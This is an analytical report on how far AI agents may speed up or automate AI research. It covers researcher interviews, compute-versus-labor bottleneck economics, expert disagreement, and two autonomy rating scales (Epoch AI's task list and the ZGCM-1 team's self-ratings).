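Owen chose sample tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time but much easier than an unsolved research problem. They were also closer to real research than the programming competition problems that many tests used.

One task was to implement a well-defined experiment. The agent would get a codebase and a set of pretrained models, replace the models' attention with a sparse version, train them a little further and measure their performance. Attention is the part of a language model that relates the tokens in a text to one another. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Sparse attention skips many of those comparisons.

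Five of the eight thought that an agent able to do this kind of work would significantly speed up AI research. The task closely matched P4's own work, which had included at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention from published papers. The other three expected little effect. P8 thought the agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project" because the code isn't very complicated.

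Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "well-defined." P7 pointed out that it could mean that the agent's training data included similar examples, or that the agent got the kind of documentation a human researcher would get. An agent that needs similar examples would be much less useful, because new research seldom has them.

The other task was to fix a bug in code that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. A program can send work to a chip in several queues, called streams, that run at the same time. If one stream reads data before another has finished writing it, the program can crash or produce wrong numbers. These errors depend on timing, so they can be hard to reproduce.

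Six participants thought an agent that could debug at this level would meaningfully speed up research, but they were reluctant to say by how much. P3 came closest to giving a figure, estimating that debugging takes about 70 percent of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails. Three participants thought help with relatively easy bugs could already make a significant difference. P5, for example, would welcome suggested fixes for simple errors and ideas for what to try next. But three warned that bugs with an explicit error message may be the easier ones. P8 thought an agent that could also fix code that runs but gives wrong results would be "infinitely more useful."

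The participants suggested several improvements to the two tests. Four wanted more variation in difficulty and in the code involved, so that an agent couldn't succeed just by having seen one close match in training. Two wanted tests to measure reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average attempt with its best one. P5 proposed dividing the sparse attention task into perhaps 15 steps and scoring each one, which would show progress before any agent could finish the whole task.

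They had no remedy for two of the weaknesses they identified, both of which concern scale. The attention task assumes that small experiments will remain useful in future research, and the debugging task may leave out problems that only arise in large systems. Test designers can fix most faults by writing more or better tasks, but testing an agent on large-scale work takes so much computing that even one test is expensive.

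Five participants said they would rather measure how much more productive researchers become with AI tools than test agents working alone. This was in line with their forecasts, as most of them expected better assistants, not independent agents. But such measurements have become harder to make. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the results of its latest experiment with software developers were unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

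P1, one of the skeptics, still saw a reason to test agents. P1 thought an assistant that works alongside a researcher could raise productivity by 20 to 50 percent at most, and considered even that optimistic. An agent that replaces the researcher's labor has no such limit. Tests of full automation might therefore reveal a sudden change earlier than measures of gradual productivity gains would.

### What "60% of my time" would mean

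P4 said that "60% of my time would be automated" by an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments. This is the most concrete estimate in the interviews, but it's easy to overinterpret.

Let p be the share of a researcher's working time that an agent takes over, and c the share that the researcher then spends on instructing the agent and checking its work. The same work now takes 1 − p + c of the original time, so the gain in labor is

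1 / (1 − p + c).

With p = 0.6 and no checking, P4 could do the same work in 40 percent of the time, a gain of 2.5. That is the upper limit for this mix of tasks, however fast the agent is, because the other 40 percent of the work would still take as long as before. If instructing and checking took a third of the time saved, c would be 0.2 and the gain would fall to about 1.7.

The same formula makes the other estimates comparable. P1's ceiling of 20 to 50 percent means saving 17 to 33 percent of working time. If P8's "hours or days" means three days in a project of 60 working days, the saving is 5 percent and the gain is a factor of 1.05. A tenfold gain would require automating 90 percent of the work and spending no time checking the results, and none of the eight researchers described anything close to that.

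All of these figures are for labor, and training runs would still take as long as before. In the ten-week Muon project, with its four weeks of coding and six of waiting, automating 60 percent of the coding would cut the total only to 7.6 weeks, a speedup of about 1.3 times. The researcher could use the free time to start a second project, but that project would also need chips.

Hours are also a poor measure of value. One participant emphasized that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than one would expect from the share of hours. People change their mix of tasks once some tasks become quicker. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates were that AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suggests that people take on extra tasks, such as building an interactive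 dashboard that the project didn't really need, because AI makes them quick.

P4's figure is a guess, too. Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests recording researchers' screens to measure where their time goes. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organizations develop time-tracking software for this purpose. Measurement would help because people can misjudge AI's effect even on work they have just done with real tools. METR reports that in an early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. P4's question was easier in that it was mostly about how P4's own time was divided, but harder in that the agent didn't exist yet.

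### Writing code in order to understand it

The arithmetic assumes that a researcher loses nothing by handing over the coding, and P8 disagreed. When someone does something completely new, P8 argued, writing the code shows them every decision the experiment involves, and they need to remember those decisions later when something goes wrong. One other participant raised the same concern. If implementation is part of how researchers come to understand a result, an agent could implement an experiment perfectly and still leave them less able to interpret it or think of the next one.

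Later evidence supports part of this. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17 percent lower and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better scores to encountering and solving errors independently, which is close to what P8 described. The experiment tested learning a tool in half an hour with a GPT-4o assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about months of research with current agents.

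The quiz scores also depended on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, scored much higher than those who let it do the work. People chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may have learned more anyway. Still, the result suggests that a researcher may be able to understand code without having written it, provided they put in the effort.

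Many programmers seem to recognize this problem and the same way around it. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 64.2 percent of survey respondents named reduced understanding of AI-generated code as a challenge. Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 said they build their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar tools could verify what the program did but not its code. That may be good enough for an ordinary application, but it's riskier in research because nobody knows in advance what the right result looks like.

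But studying an agent's code takes time, which counts toward c. If P4 spent half of the saved hours reading code closely enough to understand the experiment, the gain would drop from 2.5 to about 1.4, which is within the range P1 considered possible for an assistant.

P4 and P8 may both be right about their own work. P4 was implementing other people's published methods, so most of the important decisions were already in the papers. P8 was talking about experiments nobody had done before. Both fall under the single label of prototype engineering, but the case for handing over P4's work is much stronger.

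P8's objection also applies only while a person interprets the results. If the agent that wrote the code could analyze the results and plan the next experiment, progress would depend less on the researcher's familiarity with the code, though a person would still need that familiarity to check the agent's conclusions. But Owen's participants considered analyzing results one of the hardest parts of the job.

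## Interviews on compute limits and research judgment

Owen asked eight researchers which of their tasks AI might take over. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five other researchers to suppose that AI had already taken over everything, and to say what would still be slow. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

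### Five researchers imagine a fully automated company

The March 2024 interviews were with current or former employees of leading AI companies. Participants considered a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that person's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company gets 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on separate, additional chips. Each participant picked a past project that had taken at least a month, estimated how long the copies would need for it, and named what would keep them from going faster. Participants then estimated how quickly AI companies would get through several years' worth of ordinary progress.

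Most participants named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments already wait in line for chips, so extra labor wouldn't bring an enormous speedup. Forethought summarizes the estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster than today. The individual answers, converted to speedups, vary a lot:

| | One past project | Overall progress | Experiments, if better designed | Experiments, if run at smaller scale where possible |
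|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× over 3 years' worth, 2–2.5× over 10, 3× over 30 | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| Researcher 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× over 5 years' worth | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5–2×) | More than from removing all bugs |
| Researcher 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× over 60 years' worth | 2–4× | 10× |
| Researcher 4 | 10× | 10× over 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3× over 10 | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" |
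| Researcher 5 | No estimate | 3× over 3 years' worth, 5–10× over 10 | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

The participants also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or fade. Researcher 4's estimate falls from 10× to about 3× over the longer period, while those of Researchers 1 and 5 rise. One participant expected diminishing returns once the company had used up the easy improvements. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) within three to ten years, and thought it would give all that labor more to explore.

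Compute predictably came first, since a company with 900 times as much research labor and its usual amount of compute will almost certainly run short of compute. The copies also match the employees' skills, so participants couldn't answer that AI lacks research judgment. The interview script includes a list of ways to get around "the compute bottleneck," for use once a participant had mentioned it. The interviews therefore can't show whether compute or judgment is the bigger obstacle to automating research in the first place.

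The interviews are more informative about how tight the limit would be, because the scenario doesn't determine whether the answer is 2 or 20. Participants could also name other limits, and some did. One pointed to real-world data in fields like robotics, and another worried that the copies would create work for each other, such as reviewing one another's code. Still, the five participants came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

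### What better experiments would save

The ten-week Muon project, with four weeks of coding and six of waiting for training runs, shows why the estimates differ so much. Copies that think 30 times as fast would finish the coding in about a day, but the project would still take 6.1 weeks, a speedup of 1.6, which is close to Researcher 1's figure. Any larger gain has to come from shortening the wait for training runs. If better design speeds up the experiments by 10 to 15 percent, as Researcher 5 thought, the project would go 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. With Researcher 3's factor of 2 to 4, it would go 3.2 to 6.1 times as fast.

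Participants who expected small gains argued that many people already choose experiments well, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it, and that past experiments give only limited guidance about what to try next. Those who expected larger gains pointed out that AI could read the entire research literature. One also suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others. If so, choosing slightly better could produce very large gains.

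In the low estimates, the copies have more time to think than the employees they replace, but no better judgment. An AI that chose experiments better than the best employee might save much more. Davidson cites some evidence for this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is another guess by a small group, but it concerns skill rather than hours.

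Judgment can also save compute by preventing misguided experiments. One participant wanted to count it as a bug when a team runs an experiment and only then realizes that the question was misguided. The participant thought avoiding such bugs would bring a significant gain. Ordinary coding errors waste less compute because teams usually find them in small runs before starting a large one.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

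Writing the code is often most of the work in a small experiment, so a company with AI that writes code quickly could run many more of them. How much it would learn depends on whether the results hold in large models. One participant gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested only the small models could have dropped it.

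Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable advances are scale-dependent, meaning that they do little for small models or even harm them. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago distinguished these from improvements that help at every size. Three of the latter together let a model with 165 million parameters reach the same loss with about 3.5 times less compute. The transformer, which Josephson classes as scale-dependent, reduces compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of historical gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the gains that hold at every scale are small in total.

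But an improvement that depends on scale can still show a small benefit in small models. Chan and colleagues, for example, describe the transformer's gains at low compute as relatively small. If an advantage grows steadily with size, a team can extrapolate from several small models and see that a larger run is worth paying for. Another of Josephson's examples, multi-query attention, saves memory, which the small models of 2019 didn't need. An engineer could have calculated how much memory it would save in a large model without training one, but not how it would affect the model's quality. Josephson's classification also relies heavily on published work, because the team ran its own tests at only one size.

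Trends seen in small models may not hold in larger ones. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), small models often predict what will happen in larger ones, but only larger experiments can confirm this in a given case. Small experiments can therefore reduce the number of large ones a company needs, but they can't replace all of them.

Knowing when to distrust a result from a small model takes judgment that agents don't always have. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million. Turning off mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but turning it on raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent carried its old settings over without noticing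 that they came from a different situation, and it didn't recheck them until a person prompted it. The larger model also had to tell apart 100 kinds of image instead of 10, which may explain the reversal better than size does.

Davidson argues from history that companies don't need experiments close to the size of their largest models. For ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen. Progress should have slowed if it depended on them, and it hasn't. Josephson replies that the smaller experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred current chips is tiny compared with training GPT-4, but it would have been a very large experiment a few years earlier. Davidson's argument is therefore weaker when applied to a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing, because the historical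 record contains no long period without that growth.

Economists frame the same dispute as a question about how well labor can substitute for compute. In the version that Davidson discusses, the pace of progress is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is compute and L is labor, both measured relative to today, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. If ρ is negative, extra labor runs into a ceiling. With K fixed at 1, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, and Y can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. Estimates from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because a factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

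For the interview scenario, with 900 times the labor and the usual compute, this formula gives a speedup of 2 for ρ = −1, about 5 for ρ = −0.4, 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 17 for ρ = −0.1. The participants' range of 2 to 20 therefore covers almost all of the disagreement between economists and Davidson and does little to narrow it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether research labor can substitute for compute. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that labor can make up for scarce compute. They then assumed that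 useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Under that assumption, each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra labor achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

The result therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough, a question the data were meant to help answer. The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence mixed.

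### Having ideas and telling which are good

A larger set of interviews did not start by assuming full automation. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers how they expected AI to speed up AI research and what might stand in the way. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Most participants in the Forethought interviews named compute, but the question here was more open, and someone who didn't mention compute may still consider it important. Of those who did mention it, some meant engineering problems that companies can solve by building more, and others meant physical limits to very fast growth.

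Research judgment, which barely featured in the Forethought scenario, came up more often than compute. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many said AI lacked creativity. Two disagreed, because they thought AI could easily produce many ideas but that telling the good ones from the bad would be much harder.

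One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few, and models tend to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional. Field (2026) adds in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that developers can train a model on code by running the code to check whether it works, but nobody can label a new hypothesis as promising until someone has pursued it.

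Only two participants emphasized validation, but their account fits the optimizer project better than the majority's does, because the hard part of that project was deciding which of an agent's variants deserved a large run. Their view also connects judgment with compute, since a team that can't judge an idea in advance has to use compute to test it. Although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of taste and a shortage of compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, either one makes the other worse.

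A researcher at an AI company saw validation as the threshold for automation as a whole, arguing that human time will stop limiting progress once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Models may already have some of this ability. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. The PhD student mainly doubted that AI would come up with ideas that change the whole field, but expected it to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining within one or two years.

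### The split between companies and universities

Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field reports that 21 participants clearly addressed whether a fairly continuous path to automating AI research already exists, and 12 of those expected current trends to continue until AI can match the labor of human AI researchers. Most company researchers held this view. The academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

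Participants offered three explanations for the split. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see first-hand how new models beat expectations. The companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors. It isn't possible to tell from the interviews whether company researchers are better informed, as the second explanation implies, or less reliable, as the third does. Academics face pressures too. One participant said that raising such scenarios at a university can get a person dismissed as a crackpot.

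Some of the disagreement may also come from people describing different parts of the job. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which the professor described as an enormous search through training settings. Such a search has a score to guide it. The PhD student who doubted AI's ideas was talking about rare breakthroughs, which have no such score, so both could be right.

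The method leaves some doubt about how sharp the split is. Field developed the themes without a second person to check them. For the comparisons between groups, Anthropic's model Claude read each anonymized transcript and categorized the participant's position. The sample prompt that Field and colleagues published, which concerns a different question, includes the participant's type of organization. If the other prompts included it too, Claude may have interpreted some vague answers according to what people at companies or universities usually think, which would exaggerate the difference.

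The sample isn't typical of the field either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion," eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through contacts and referrals. The academics in the study had probably thought more about automating AI research than most of their colleagues, who may well be more skeptical.

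### Why evidence may not settle the disagreement

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought the two sides together in July 2025, in a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Unlike people interviewed separately, the participants could respond to one another's arguments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the results but doesn't count how many participants held each view, so the workshop is most useful for the assumptions it brought out.

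Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four levels, roughly from easier to harder to automate: software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments; ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them; and strategy and leadership, such as setting directions and priorities. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two levels, although *TasteVal* (2026) has since measured how well models design and interpret experiments separately from how well they implement them.

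The ladder's rungs are ordered by a judgment about apparent difficulty, and they overlap. For example, designing a large software system can take more sophistication than running a simple experiment. Interpretation is also hard to place, because the ladder puts analysis on the second rung, with conducting experiments, but identifying the takeaways on the third.

On this account, the work that resists automation is often "messy." A task is messy if its goal is imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or changing systems, or its success is hard to measure. A task can therefore be messy even if its results can be checked. For example, an agent that allocates a company's chips among competing teams might eventually get a clear measure of success, but it would still have to know what each team needs and deal with changing priorities.

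Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of the work, and each improvement helps to overcome the next obstacle, so progress keeps accelerating.
- **Fizzle:** AI also automates more and more, but the research doesn't yield enough to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off.
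- **Amdahl's law:** Some tasks stay with people, and these limit the overall pace however fast the rest becomes.
- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep discovering that progress requires new ones that AI can't yet do.

The same observation can fit several of these views. If AI takes over a larger share of research tasks each year, someone who expects an explosion can see the remaining tasks running out, while someone who expects a bottleneck can reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so their share is weak evidence about the rest. Failures are also ambiguous. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the other as a problem with the software that connects the model to the computer. Both sides can dismiss a surprise as temporary, so new data may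 not change many minds until a limit either appears or fails to appear.

If people at AI companies keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds, that would support the "expanding pie" view. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how companies divide their compute between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI. A growing AI share would suggest that managers trust the models' research judgment enough to use scarce chips on experiments the models design. Only the companies could supply the compute figures, and they may regard them as a trade secret.

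## Task lists rated by experts and development teams

Owen sorted eight research tasks into easier, harder and unclear, and Toner and colleagues placed theirs in four ranked groups. Labels this broad can't show much change, because AI could take over half of "debugging" without the task's label changing. In 2026, two groups instead gave each task a numerical level. Three researchers at Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies and rated them as outsiders. A Chinese team that had trained its own language model rated its own work in 11 broad categories and published every individual answer.

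### Why the standard catalog is too coarse

Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure AI agents, the database holds 18,797 task statements, and 17,951 of them have a valid rating of how important the task is to its job. (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored the same number.) O*NET covers about 1,000 jobs, so each has roughly 19 statements on average.

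This is enough to compare dentists with truck drivers, but not to follow one unusual job closely. The occupation closest to AI researcher, "Computer and Information Research Scientists," has only 15 tasks, and the first is broad enough to cover nearly the whole Muon project.

Economists have no standard size for a task. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* quotes a definition from the economist David Autor, "a unit of work activity that produces output," with examples that range from moving an object to resolving a discrepancy. Correcting one line of code and training a whole model both fit that definition. Anyone who makes a task list therefore has to decide how finely to divide the work, and that decision affects every total computed from the list.

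### More than sixty tasks in six categories

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published their list in June 2026 in an Epoch AI newsletter for more informal pieces, which represent only their authors' views. They were dissatisfied with the usual ways of forecasting when AI will automate AI research. Forecasters often extend a trend in computing power or in METR's "time horizon," the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Epoch AI objects that the tests behind the time horizon leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once or working without a clear criterion for success. A full list of tasks would show which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

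The authors compiled the list by reviewing earlier literature and brainstorming. An online glossary, Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), says they also interviewed AI researchers, but Epoch AI's own account mentions no interviews. Interviews matter here because outsiders can easily miss work that never reaches a published paper, like the cluster problems that P5, one of Owen's interviewees, spent so much time on. The authors ask readers to report missing or badly described tasks.

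The six categories follow the research cycle: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each one takes something in and passes something on. Run, for example, might take in a finished benchmark with its supporting software and pass on a set of final results. It has three subcategories:

- **Monitoring runs:** watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems and bringing the run back to a healthy state.
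- **Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large clusters working, busy and quick to recover from faults.
- **Inference reliability engineering:** keeping the models that serve users stable and fast.

The last of these concerns a company's customers more than its experiments, so the list covers more than the workflow Owen described. Of the other tasks Epoch AI mentions, deciding which experiment to run next presumably falls under Decide, writing experiment code under Build, and writing a memo of the main takeaways under Communicate.

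The authors divided tasks that require research judgment, or "taste," more finely than other tasks, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. Their example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. In the Muon project, this approach would separate the decision to pay for a larger run from the coding and tuning that led up to it.

### What the levels from 0 to 5 mean

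Each task has a number for how far the authors think current AI systems automate it.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Works much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Clearly speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
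| 3 | Collaborates | Large pieces of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

For example, when tuning Muon's learning rate, a researcher at level 1 asks a chatbot for typical values. At level 2, AI helps the researcher write the test script faster. At level 3, AI writes and runs the tests that the researcher specifies, and the researcher picks the best value. At level 4, the researcher asks for a good learning rate and approves the agent's recommendation. At level 5, the next training run starts with the agent's value. Levels 1 to 3 are partial automation and level 5 is full automation. Level 4 is close to full automation, but someone still has to be available to approve the result, and if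 approving it takes long enough, a level 4 task may save less labor than a level 2 task.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 1 and 2 differ mostly in how much AI helps, while the higher levels depend on who does the work and who makes the decisions. An agent that writes large pieces of code under close direction is at level 3 even if directing it takes a person as long as writing the code themselves.

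Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. The individual ratings are in a companion document with examples of each level. The essay presenting the list doesn't discuss which tasks were rated highest or lowest, or why, and it doesn't report how far its three authors agreed. The level definitions don't cover whether a program can check the result, what the computing costs or how much judgment the task takes. A rubric like the one by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink uses such features to predict what AI could learn. Epoch AI's levels describe how people and AI divide the work now. A task could be at level 2 because nobody can verify the output, because a failed attempt would waste a week on a cluster, or because nobody has connected the agent to the right software.

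### Nine developers rate their own workflow

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a language model with 7.39 billion parameters that two institutes in China, the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, trained from scratch. Agents worked on every stage, including writing and running filters for the training data, submitting jobs to the cluster and reading the logs when something failed. They also sped up training substantially by measuring how data moved through the team's storage system and changing how the training software read it. The team credits that improvement entirely to the agents.

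Nine core contributors then rated 11 categories of work, which gives 99 ratings. The scale has five levels:

- **L1, basic assistance:** people direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with single steps.
- **L2, partial automation:** AI carries out a procedure that people have specified, and people deal with the exceptions.
- **L3, conditional autonomy:** AI adapts and manages routine work, but people approve consequential decisions.
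- **L4, high autonomy:** AI plans, carries out and revises the work by itself, within goals and limits that people have set.
- **L5, full autonomy:** AI also identifies research objectives and coordinates work across the stages of development.

*ZGCM-1* defines every level separately for each category. In architecture design, an L2 agent sets up established designs and runs variants that people have defined. At L3, the agent proposes and compares its own variants, but a person approves major changes. At L4, the agent gets a capability target and a resource limit and searches for an architecture by itself. These specific criteria should leave less room for interpretation than one general definition for every kind of work.

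After the individual ratings, the team agreed on one level for each category. The table shows how many of the nine contributors chose each level. "Operators" are the low-level chip programs called kernels in other sources.

| Category | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Team's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment engineering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
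| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Operator design | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Resource platform management | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference frameworks | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
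| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

The team concludes that agents have much more autonomy in operational work than in design. It doesn't publish the contributors' reasons, so readers can only infer what explains the difference.

Checkability alone doesn't explain architecture design's low rating well. To choose an attention design, the team trained several candidates on 10 billion tokens each, using eight GPUs, and measured their loss and speed. A design with five layers of short-range attention for every layer of full attention was the fastest, and its loss of 1.93 equaled that of full attention in every layer. A three-to-one design had a slightly lower loss, 1.92, but ran more slowly. A program can produce all of these numbers, but somebody still had to think of comparing these designs and decide that 0.01 of loss mattered less than speed in a model meant for very long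 texts. Architecture design may have rated low because of such choices, even though this test took fairly little compute and was easy to score.

Monitoring is more straightforward. In one training job, the team found a fault and confirmed its repair by tracking a single number, the job's speed. After the team resumed the job, its speed fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second on each GPU. A first fix recovered only part of the loss, but clearing unused memory every 100 steps brought the speed back to 585.

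The criteria cover both compute cost and judgment. An agent at L3 in experimentation has to refer budget changes to a person, while one at L4 works within set resource limits. A team whose runs cost a hundred times as much would probably keep more decisions for people, and would then give the same agent a lower rating. Judgment defines the top of the scale, since only an agent that finds its own research objectives reaches L5. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5, so contributors rarely saw agents choosing research objectives, but the ratings don't measure how well an agent would choose them.

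### Where the nine disagreed

No category got the same rating from everyone. If one picks two contributors and a category at random, the two gave the same level about 53 percent of the time and came within one level of each other 88 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because L4 alone accounts for 41 of the 99 ratings. Had people picked levels at random in the same overall proportions, they would have matched about 31 percent of the time. A standard measure, Fleiss' kappa, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

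(0.525 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309) ≈ 0.31.

This is modest agreement for nine people on the same project with the same tools. The measure is harsh in one respect, because it counts a disagreement between L3 and L4 as heavily as one between L1 and L4.

Individual contributors account for much of the spread. Contributor 1's rating was always the highest or tied for highest. Contributor 5 alone gave the lowest rating for data acquisition, platform management, evaluation and deployment. The other eight ratings for deployment were all L4. Contributor 5 also gave L4 to experimentation and operator design, so strictness alone doesn't explain the low ratings. Perhaps people rated the agents they had worked with and had to guess about the rest. *ZGCM-1* identifies the raters only by number, so readers can't give more weight to whoever knew a category best.

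Despite these differences, all nine contributors placed experimentation and monitoring at least one level above both architecture design and learning algorithm design. This gap is better evidence than any of the levels taken alone, because a comparison within one person's ratings doesn't depend on how generously that person rates.

The levels the team agreed on are harder to interpret. In six of the 11 categories, at least six people, a majority, chose L4 (high autonomy), but the team assigned L4 to only two of them. For data acquisition it settled on L3, which nobody had chosen. Six contributors had chosen L4 and three had chosen L1 or L2, so L3 looks like a compromise between people who may have had different work in mind. *ZGCM-1* describes the levels as consensus judgments informed by the ratings and doesn't explain the individual decisions. The team's caution may be reasonable, since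 people who built an agent system have some reason to rate it highly. But a reader who sees only the final levels wouldn't know that most contributors chose L4 in four other categories.

### Why equal numbers don't match

Both scales end at 5, and both have a level 4 just short of full autonomy. Neither source compares them, so the placements below are illustrative.

| What happens in a set of experiments | Epoch AI | *ZGCM-1* |
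|---|---|---|
| AI completes lines of code and explains errors | 1 or 2 | L1 |
| AI runs tests that a person has fully specified and hands back the failures | 3 | L2 |
| AI plans routine experiments, and a person approves the result and any extra spending | 4 | L3 |
| AI plans, runs and analyzes experiments toward a given goal without routine help | 5 | L4 |
| AI also chooses the goal | 5 | L5 |

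An L4 from the ZGCM team can therefore correspond to a 5 on Epoch AI's scale, and an L2 to a 3. The ZGCM team's scale has no zero, and its L1 covers two of Epoch AI's levels. Plotting both sets of ratings on one axis would make the ZGCM team's agents look less autonomous than they are by Epoch AI's definitions.

The scales also treat speed differently. *ZGCM-1* states that its levels measure autonomy, not productivity or quality, and that help at a low level can be very valuable. Code completion that doubled a programmer's speed would still be L1 on its scale, but would be level 2 on Epoch AI's because the speedup is meaningful. An architecture group at L2 may therefore still be getting a great deal done with AI.

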